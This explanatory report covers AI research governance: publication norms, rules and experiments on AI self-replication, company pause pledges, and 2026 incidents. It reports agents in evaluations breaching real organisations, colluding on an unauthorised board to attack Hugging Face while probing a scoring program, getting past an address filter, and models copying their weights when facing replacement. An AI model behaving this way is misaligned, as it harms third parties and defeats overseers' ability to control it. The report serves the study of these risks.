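- Researchers would publish the results they expect, including effects on society, before starting a project. Many psychologists already publish their hypotheses in advance.
- The requirements for publication would become tougher as reviewers' estimate of the risk rose.
- Panels of outside experts could help to set an acceptable level of risk, and conferences would keep a record of papers they had rejected as too risky.

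The record of rejections might be the most useful of these, because it would give later reviewers precedents. Conferences would need to keep the technical details private, or the record would become a guide to dangerous research. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for researchers who work on language, already has a committee that handles ethical review, and the committee added members in early 2026, according to ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026).

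Stanford's Ethics and Society Review avoids the timing problem because grant applicants go through it before they receive any money. They can easily change a plan at that stage, since they haven't yet spent months on it or become attached to the result.

Members of Stanford's team published their findings in December 2021 and described how research in industry could use the same method. A company that did so would be reviewing its own spending, so its review panel would need authority to delay a project that executives wanted. A review before the work starts also comes when people know least about what a system will do, so it would work better alongside the IEEE committee's triggers for further review.

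### GPT-2 and the attempt to agree on publication norms

In 2019 most AI researchers published their models as a matter of course, so holding one back was unusual. That year OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in stages, starting with smaller and less capable versions. OpenAI worried that people would misuse the full model, for instance to produce misleading articles in bulk. A staged release lets outsiders study a weaker version first and gives the developer time to look for signs of misuse before it publishes the full model, which it can't take back.

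The delay is useful only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. If another laboratory needs six months to reproduce the work and then releases it, the first laboratory's caution has delayed public access by at most six months. For the delay to last longer, other developers have to follow a similar rule.

In May 2020 the Partnership on AI, the industry group that Aguirre had hoped would encourage cooperation, held two workshops with the Montreal institute on publication norms. The institute concluded that existing norms were fragmented and often contradictory, and called for a standard approach across many countries. Its own recommendations to conferences and journals were voluntary.

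There was also a disagreement about secrecy. Cryptographers publish their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses, and the institute thought AI needed similar scrutiny. For example, someone might have corrupted a model's training data, and outsiders are less likely to notice if they can't inspect the model. That is a good reason to let independent researchers examine a powerful system, but not to let everyone download it.

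In 2019, OpenAI was deciding when to publish GPT-2, and publication is permanent. Developers who limit the release of their strongest models in 2026 face a different choice. If they keep the weights and let chosen customers use the model over the internet, they can later cut off a customer or add a safeguard, which gives them much better control over misuse. However, each company can choose its own customers and conditions, whereas the people who worked on publication norms wanted one standard for everyone. A limited release also restricts only outsiders, so the company's own staff can go on using the model, including to build the next one.

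### Research that nobody publishes

If a company's engineers use an AI model to improve the software that trains the next model, and the company needs no grant and submits no paper, neither funders nor conference reviewers see the work. A ban on publishing, which is a severe penalty for a university professor, would hardly affect an engineer there.

A professional code can still apply to some of the people involved. An engineer who belongs to AAAI and thinks the project is dangerous has a duty under AAAI's code to report it. She should normally keep her employer's secrets, but the code makes an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, she should disclose the details only to "appropriate authorities", and it isn't obvious who those would be for a general worry about self-improving AI.

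The engineer would also be risking her job. Under ACM's procedures, retaliating against someone who reports a violation in good faith is inconsistent with the code. If her manager was an ACM member and fired her for reporting, ACM could expel the manager, but it couldn't give her the job back.

Many of her colleagues may not belong to either society. Of the 105 professional developers in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, 51 had heard of ACM and only 39 knew that it had a code of ethics. Since 2023, ACM has been exploring how it might apply the code to non-members. It could perhaps bar those who break the code from its conferences and journals, but this would have little effect on engineers who never publish.

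## Self-replication: from a rule on paper to a measured capability

A code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in October 2023 and a statement that senior AI scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 both deal directly with AI systems that copy themselves, which the ACM and AAAI codes do not. Nine months later, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had already crossed the "self-replicating red line". Whether they had depends on exactly what a rule against self-replication forbids.

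### A risk to test for and a line not to cross

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance. It lists risks to which developers "commit to devote attention" when they test a model, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Under the code, developers should test in secure environments at several points, particularly before release. They should also keep records and work with others to reduce the risks they find.

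A company that tests a model, finds that it can copy itself and records this has therefore done most of what the clause calls for. Under another part of the code, organisations should not develop systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but the code doesn't specify how much ability to replicate would be substantial. The wording on training other models is also very broad, because developers routinely use one model to produce training data for another. Even so, the code's mention of self-replication was news in 2023. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* presented the code as a tacit endorsement of the controversial view that AI may threaten humanity's existence.

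The Beijing statement, titled *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the statement's 24 signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The statement rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

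This red line is much stricter than the Asilomar principle, which called only for strict control of systems designed to self-replicate. It forbids the ability to self-replicate, so it applies before any copying happens and whether or not anyone designed the system to copy itself. The signatories seem to have had a choice between forbidding an ability and forbidding its use, since their red line on cyberattacks also forbids the ability, while the one on seeking power forbids a system to "take actions" that unduly increase its influence.

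The signatories wanted governments to enforce the red lines. Developers would have to register their largest models and training runs and show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The signatories could not legislate, so none of this was binding. The rule is also worded as a prohibition on AI systems, which nobody can fine. Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose red lines that constrain both AI systems and the people and organisations behind them, which is closer to what a regulator would need.

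### Breaking replication into parts

The Beijing signatories wanted reliable tests for each red line before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing it. Most tests of self-replication look at some or all of four abilities:

- obtaining computing resources, such as a rented server
- obtaining a copy of the model, meaning its weights and the program that lets it act
- getting that copy to run on the new machine
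- keeping it running there

To spread without help, a system must complete all four steps in sequence. If it succeeded at each step 60 percent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete the sequence in 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, of its attempts. Scores on separate steps can therefore make a system look much closer to replicating than it is. But a system that always fails one step may need only one improvement to replicate.

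METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, ran an early test of this kind. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also requires a system to make money and change its approach when a plan fails. They built four agents by connecting versions of GPT-4 and Claude to programs that could run commands and browse the web, and gave each 12 tasks.

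The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All nine involved simple tasks: finding a password in a file, making a phone call, listing news headlines or looking up a number on Wikipedia. Three of the harder tasks resembled parts of replication. They were installing a small open model on a rented server, writing a new agent, and making sure an agent's program restarts after a shutdown. No agent completed any of these three, and one agent did not save the key for the server it was setting up.

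When a model refused a task, the researchers edited its answer so that it continued, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. They concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild, but warned that their tests could not rule out that ability in the next generation of models.

### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan tested the whole sequence at once. They used two open-weight models, which anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. The agent started in a folder that held its own code and weights, and it succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end.

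The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10. Neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the agent identified a possible conflict with another program and shut down the server running its own model, which ended the attempt.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 19 to 81 percent for Llama and 55 to nearly 100 percent for Qwen. But one clean success is enough to show that a system can replicate itself at all.

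The team's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems in ten trials each. This time the agent had to set up its copy in a separate virtual machine. The instruction included the credentials for getting one, but the researchers had left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The best succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 3. Systems with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.69).

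The results for the 21 systems that never succeeded are harder to interpret. A system that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance of failing ten trials in a row and appearing unable to replicate. A developer would need about 300 trials without a success to be 95 percent confident that a system succeeds less than 1 percent of the time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models than these and reported little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues attributed the difference to the companies' agent software, and said the companies had not published enough detail for others to check. The tasks also differed. According to the Fudan team's own comparison, OpenAI's test of obtaining resources involved a Bitcoin wallet, whereas the Fudan agents received working credentials in their instructions.

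### RepliBench and the results of 2026

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. It scores the component abilities of self-replication separately, with tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

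Models did better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

The most detailed figures from 2026 come from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents had no login for a second machine, so they had to break into it through a weakness the researchers had put there and then install a working copy of a model. Agents based on Claude and GPT copied a Qwen model instead of themselves, because the companies that make Claude and GPT do not publish the models' weights.

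| Model | What it copied | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 29 | 81% of 36 | 73% of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |

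Air and colleagues report the rates without refusals. Those are the right figures for measuring ability, particularly with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can try to train the refusals away. The last column is more relevant to how often these models, as released, would comply with such a request.

In a separate run, one copy of Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and spread to three more machines, with each copy setting up the next. The chain covered Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued. But they had prepared every target, and in the main tests each had one easy weakness and no other defences. The experiment shows that replication can continue from copy to copy, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen on a well-maintained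 network.

In October 2026 Anthropic's testing team warned that small models might soon copy themselves across smart televisions, cameras and other household devices, leaving no central point to shut down, according to Business Today's *Anthropic warns of AI may soon hijack smart devices to replicate themselves*. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, reports secondhand that an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 spread through all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and through seven in the other. The researchers had configured the devices to make access easy, and GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on them instead of a copy of itself. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considered the threat less novel than it seems because ordinary computer worms have spread from machine to machine for decades, though they usually can't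 work out what to do when an unfamiliar machine behaves unexpectedly.

### Whether the Fudan systems crossed the line

Pan and colleagues defined self-replication as a system creating a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it can access. Their systems did this without human help once each trial began. Anticipating the objection that this was mere copying, they noted that the agent had to work out what it consisted of, install missing software, start two programs and fix whatever went wrong. The copy could then take instructions, including one to copy itself again.

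However, they cite the Asilomar Principles as a warning that the ability to self-replicate and self-improve is enough for AI to outsmart humanity one day. The principles contain no such warning.

The opposing view is that a rule against self-replication is meant to stop AI from spreading where nobody wants it. On this view, the Fudan experiment didn't show that kind of spread, because the team supplied the weights and the machine and gave the order to copy. Air and colleagues drew this distinction when they described the Fudan work as replication by an agent that already had access to its target. The technology site BGR also pointed out that the December paper had not been peer reviewed.

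The Beijing wording supports both sides. The Fudan researchers approved every copy and assisted by providing a place to put it, so no system in the trials copied itself without approval and assistance. But the rule is about what a system is able to do. An agent that copies itself when a researcher tells it to could presumably do the same when a criminal tells it to, or when it misunderstands some other task. The researchers' approval did not give the systems any of the skills they used, so the trials are still good evidence about ability.

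The objection about assistance is stronger, because an agent that needs a login may fail without one, but it doesn't apply equally to everything the researchers supplied. METR had not required its agents to steal their own weights, reasoning that weights might leak. Anyone could already download the weights of Llama and Qwen. It was therefore fairly realistic to give an agent its own files, but not to give it a machine.

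On balance, the December 2024 claim went further than its evidence, which showed only that the systems could do the last part of self-replication. Palisade's experiment 17 months later mostly answered this objection, at least for machines with poor security. Well-defended machines are different, and anyone who still denies that the ability exists has to rely on that difference, but many machines have poor security.

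Some evidence also bears on whether models would copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. They also cite a 2024 study in which models that expected to be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere. These situations were staged, so the results don't necessarily contradict those of the UK institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts.

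It is also unclear what counts as a copy. The highest rate in Palisade's results, 81 percent, was for Claude Opus 4.6 installing a Qwen model. The Qwen model is not an exact copy of Opus, and if it is clearly weaker, it isn't a new system "of similar or greater abilities" either, so the Beijing rule might not cover this case. The same applies to GLM-5.2 and its smaller model. A system that fills a network with weaker models could still do a lot of damage.

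Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested other routes to replication. Besides copying its weights with small changes, a language model can write instructions for training its offspring, or teach a new model from samples of its own output. Small models could reproduce in these ways and evolve under selection. Teaching an offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. The nanotechnologists wanted replicators that could not evolve, and Hintze found that language models can stop evolving on their own by lowering their mutation rate to zero. That may limit how far such models evolve, but unchanged copies can still spread.

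### Three different rules

More careful drafting could have prevented much of this argument, because the rule "AI must not copy itself without human approval" can mean at least three things.

| Rule | Who breaches it | A laboratory that tests its model and finds it can replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the ability | Whoever builds or keeps a system that could copy itself | Is in breach |
| Ban on the act | Whoever is responsible for a system that copies itself without approval | Is not in breach if it approved the test |
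| Duty to test | A developer that does not check | Has complied |

The Beijing red line bans the ability to replicate. It offers the most protection, because it applies before anything has spread, but it is awkward for anyone who investigates the danger. A language model by itself can only produce text. The Fudan researchers connected models to software that could run commands, and the combination could replicate. To show that such systems exist, they may therefore have built systems that the rule forbids. They also released the software so that others could repeat the work. BGR asked whether anyone should try telling an AI to clone itself.

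Such experiments are worth doing because without them nobody would know whether the rule was being kept. A ban on the ability with no exception for research would also reward companies for not testing, since only those that test could find a violation they had to admit. The Beijing signatories partly dealt with this by placing the burden of proof on developers, so that an untested model can't be presumed safe. But safety is hard to prove, both because of the hundreds of trials involved and because, as METR noted, better software or further training could give the same model abilities that a test had missed. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can do that further training.

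An exception for research could include conditions on containment, as the NIH guidelines did for recombinant DNA. The Fudan team began with two computers on a local network and moved to a single isolated machine only after the first agent had copied itself. Palisade ran most of its trials on an isolated network, but its longest chain used ordinary rented servers in four countries. If a rule had set containment levels, both teams could have known beforehand what precautions they needed.

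In a passage that Pan and colleagues reproduce, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes banning any attempt at self-replication, successful or not, because an attempt indicates "unacceptable intent". He thinks that simple attempts are relatively easy to define and detect. In the Fudan trials, though, an attempt indicated only that the agent had followed its instructions. A ban on attempts therefore needs an exception for approved copies and a definition of approval.

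Suppose an engineer tells an agent to keep a website's chatbot running over a weekend. Traffic doubles, and the agent starts three more copies of the chatbot's model on the company's servers. If the agent runs on the same model, it has copied itself. The engineer approved the goal but never mentioned copies. This looks like a breach of a rule that requires *explicit* approval, but it would be ordinary maintenance under a looser rule. A workable rule might let people approve copies in advance, up to a fixed number and on named machines. Monitoring software could then check those limits.

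The main weakness of a ban on the act of self-replication is that it punishes someone only after the copying has happened. If the copies have spread by then, people have to find and disable every one. The ban works best when an early attempt fails or stays inside the company.

A duty to test, which is roughly what the Hiroshima code contains, creates no problem for researchers and produces the kind of figures the other two rules depend on. However, it doesn't require developers to act on the results. A developer could find a success rate of 81 percent, publish it and still release the model the next day.

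These rules work better in combination. Together they could require a developer to test for replication in a contained setting, add safeguards or stop if the model passes a set level, and prevent unapproved copying regardless of the result. Company safety frameworks once came close to the second requirement. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for its third level of safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic reclassified it as a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities that can hold up a release to a list of research topics.

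Anthropic removed its self-replication threshold in the same year that its Opus 4.6 installed working copies of another model in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4, two generations earlier, had succeeded in 2 out of 36. A company might still reasonably argue that copying is harmless unless a model can also do something dangerous, and that other thresholds cover those dangers.

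## Company promises to pause, and what happened to them

Most research on general AI now happens inside companies, so the companies wrote most of the rules that apply to it. Several promised to stop under certain conditions. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best known of these promises, and both it and OpenAI paused some work for reasons the promises did not cover.

### Promises made in advance

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains one of the earliest promises to pause. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It said that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

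OpenAI's promise to help a competitor reach AGI first is one that few companies would make. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival had good values, and would have to estimate the rival's chances without seeing its unreleased models. The clause also doesn't cover two companies that get close to AGI at about the same time. OpenAI has apparently never invoked it. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said the company had reached AGI. If that is right, no rival can now reach it first.

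Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 depended on Anthropic's own models instead. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls this kind of rule an if-then commitment. It works in four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous ability and the safeguards a model with that ability would need.
2. It tests its models for the ability.
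3. If a model has the ability, the company puts the safeguards in place.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company pauses until they are.

Suppose tests in March show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company needs until June to protect the model against theft and misuse. Under the policy, the company would have to wait until June.

The third step has had effects. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the policy's third level of safeguards, after evaluators found that it might help novices build bioweapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards. The fourth step was apparently never triggered.

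In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The promise to pause now covered many companies besides Anthropic, but each company chose its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting them too high for any model to reach. The commitments were voluntary and had no penalties. They may still have encouraged companies to write frameworks, and METR's *Featured Research* describes an analysis of twelve that companies have published.

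### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they set them at different levels.

One of Anthropic's is "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speed-up comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

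The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months.

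OpenAI's Critical level therefore requires something like a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's lower threshold doesn't require a pause. By the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

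OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex rated the model below High for self-improvement. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds fairly close to the assistant described in the High threshold. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A manager would not expect to intervene that often in an experienced engineer's work.

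### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards, and the warning signs for it, before training a model that needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, it had set ability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning-sign tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had published that change in a marked-up copy of the policy but hadn't mentioned it in the main version history.

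Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company replaced the pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one careful company stops and the others carry on.

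Kaplan's argument is sound but incomplete. Rivals already existed in 2023, and a promise to pause unilaterally is useful only if it still holds when rivals don't pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new rule, Anthropic would keep going when it was level with a competitor, which is when both companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

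The pledge had also become more expensive to keep. Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion when the company made the pledge and $380 billion when it withdrew the pledge. A pause that cost 1 percent of the company's value would have cost $40 million in 2023 and $3.8 billion in 2026. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the dates don't show that money caused the withdrawal.

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had defended early revisions of this kind of policy in advance. He thought that rigorous research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should adopt rough commitments and improve them as they find problems, just as they do with their products. He argued that critics should care less about gaps in the first draft than about whether companies keep revising and eventually resolve the open questions. This is a good defence of changing a test that turned out to measure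 the wrong thing. It's a weaker defence of the February change, because Kaplan justified it by saying that competitors hadn't stopped, not that Anthropic had learned that pausing was unnecessary.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge, apparently before any model had triggered a pause, so it didn't break the pledge. But for anyone who had relied on it, withdrawing it was little different from breaking it.

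### Models that broke out of tests

The company frameworks rely on testing to find out whether a model is dangerous. In 2026, several of the tests themselves caused harm.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations, in incidents dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the breaches happened during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

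The largest incident began at OpenAI on July 11, during a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted until July 13.

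METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. They did not seem to be trying to get money, or even the answers to the test. An agent trained to get high scores has a reason to study whatever awards them, and in this case hundreds of agents broke into another company to do so.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. This delay is a serious problem for a promise to pause, because a company can't stop a system in response to behaviour it hasn't noticed.

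A company can look for this weakness beforehand. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and in March reported several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring after a similar exercise. However, these exercises needed the companies' consent, and the OpenAI findings came out three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

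### The pauses of August and September

Both companies paused some work after the incidents. OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 |
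| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the training, announced on August 31 |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |

The details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and press reports on the September pause. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in a training run got past a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned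 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

So companies that had not invoked their advance promises did pause once something had gone wrong, probably partly because an incident settles most of the questions a threshold leaves open. Nobody at OpenAI had to estimate whether its agents might attack another company. Engineers could also look for the specific hole the agents had used, which gave them some idea of when they could restart. Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic might have had to stop for an unknown period because of a harm nobody had seen, while its rivals continued.

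These pauses were still weak protection, because each company decided what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, and the next incident came 23 days later. Pausing after an incident also works only if the first incident is small enough to recover from. Hugging Face could repair its systems, but people might not be able to recall a runaway system that had spread widely.

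Written rules may still have had some influence. A company that has named risks, appointed people to watch for them and built ways to halt a training run can react faster than one that hasn't. The evidence doesn't show how much of the preparation came from the frameworks and how much from public pressure after the attack.

### Approaching the threshold

While it dealt with these incidents, Anthropic was also nearing its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

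In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR said that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

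In its August report, Anthropic said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The report covered events only up to July 15 (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). METR later compared this public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

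Anthropic gave a more direct warning as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A US company must first file an S-1, which describes its business and risks for investors. In an amended filing at the start of November, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. It added that it had not always noticed faster progress promptly and might miss it again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic had not yet found that any current model exceeded this threshold.

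A company that misleads investors in an S-1 risks legal penalties. California's SB 53 also bars large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their own safety frameworks. But its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic had far more at stake in the share sale, which may partly explain why the filing was franker than the August report, although its research had also sped up in the meantime. Some incentives also worked against caution. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan in the filing. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

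### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal test scores, records of computing power and the code staff had produced, and they interviewed about 15 people. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's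 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez they can't explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7.

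Other figures for AI's role at Anthropic vary widely because they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude writes | Over 90% | Deciding what to build may matter more than writing it |
| Research and development work that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Code merged per day in spring 2026, compared with 2021 to 2024 | 8 times | More code is not the same as more research |
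| Staff's estimate of their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls on the messaging service Slack |
| Rise in benchmark scores | 1.9 times | Covers mainly tasks with answers that are easy to check |

Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports the first figure, which comes from Anthropic's S-1. The fourth comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict the benchmark result. If half of the research process went 12 times as fast and the other half (waiting for training runs, for example) took as long as before, the whole process would go about 1.85 times as fast.

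Thomas Kwa of METR examined what the code figure implies (Kwa, 2026). Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, he found in every model he tried that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The assumption is doubtful because programmers may accept longer or less useful code when an agent writes it in seconds. A researcher's output can also double without doubling the company's progress if experiments must wait for chips.

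METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration was 1.3 or 3 times. The index might overstate the acceleration because it favours tasks that are easy to check and because the earlier rate may have been unusually low. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration if the most recent gains mattered more than the average since October. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

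Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, particularly since a company can cross the threshold by *expecting* a doubling. But the estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, its confidence interval includes values above and below 2, and METR's baseline isn't exactly the one in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic therefore can't say with confidence whether it has crossed the threshold, even though the threshold is numerical.

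Cotra also warned that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling isn't enough to show that it compounds. In the growth model dA/dt = cA^p, a company's pace could double because it adopted a useful tool once, which would raise c, or because each improvement makes the next one easier, which would mean a high p. These explanations predict very different results for 2027.

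### Redactions and critics

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Because the evidence is missing, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

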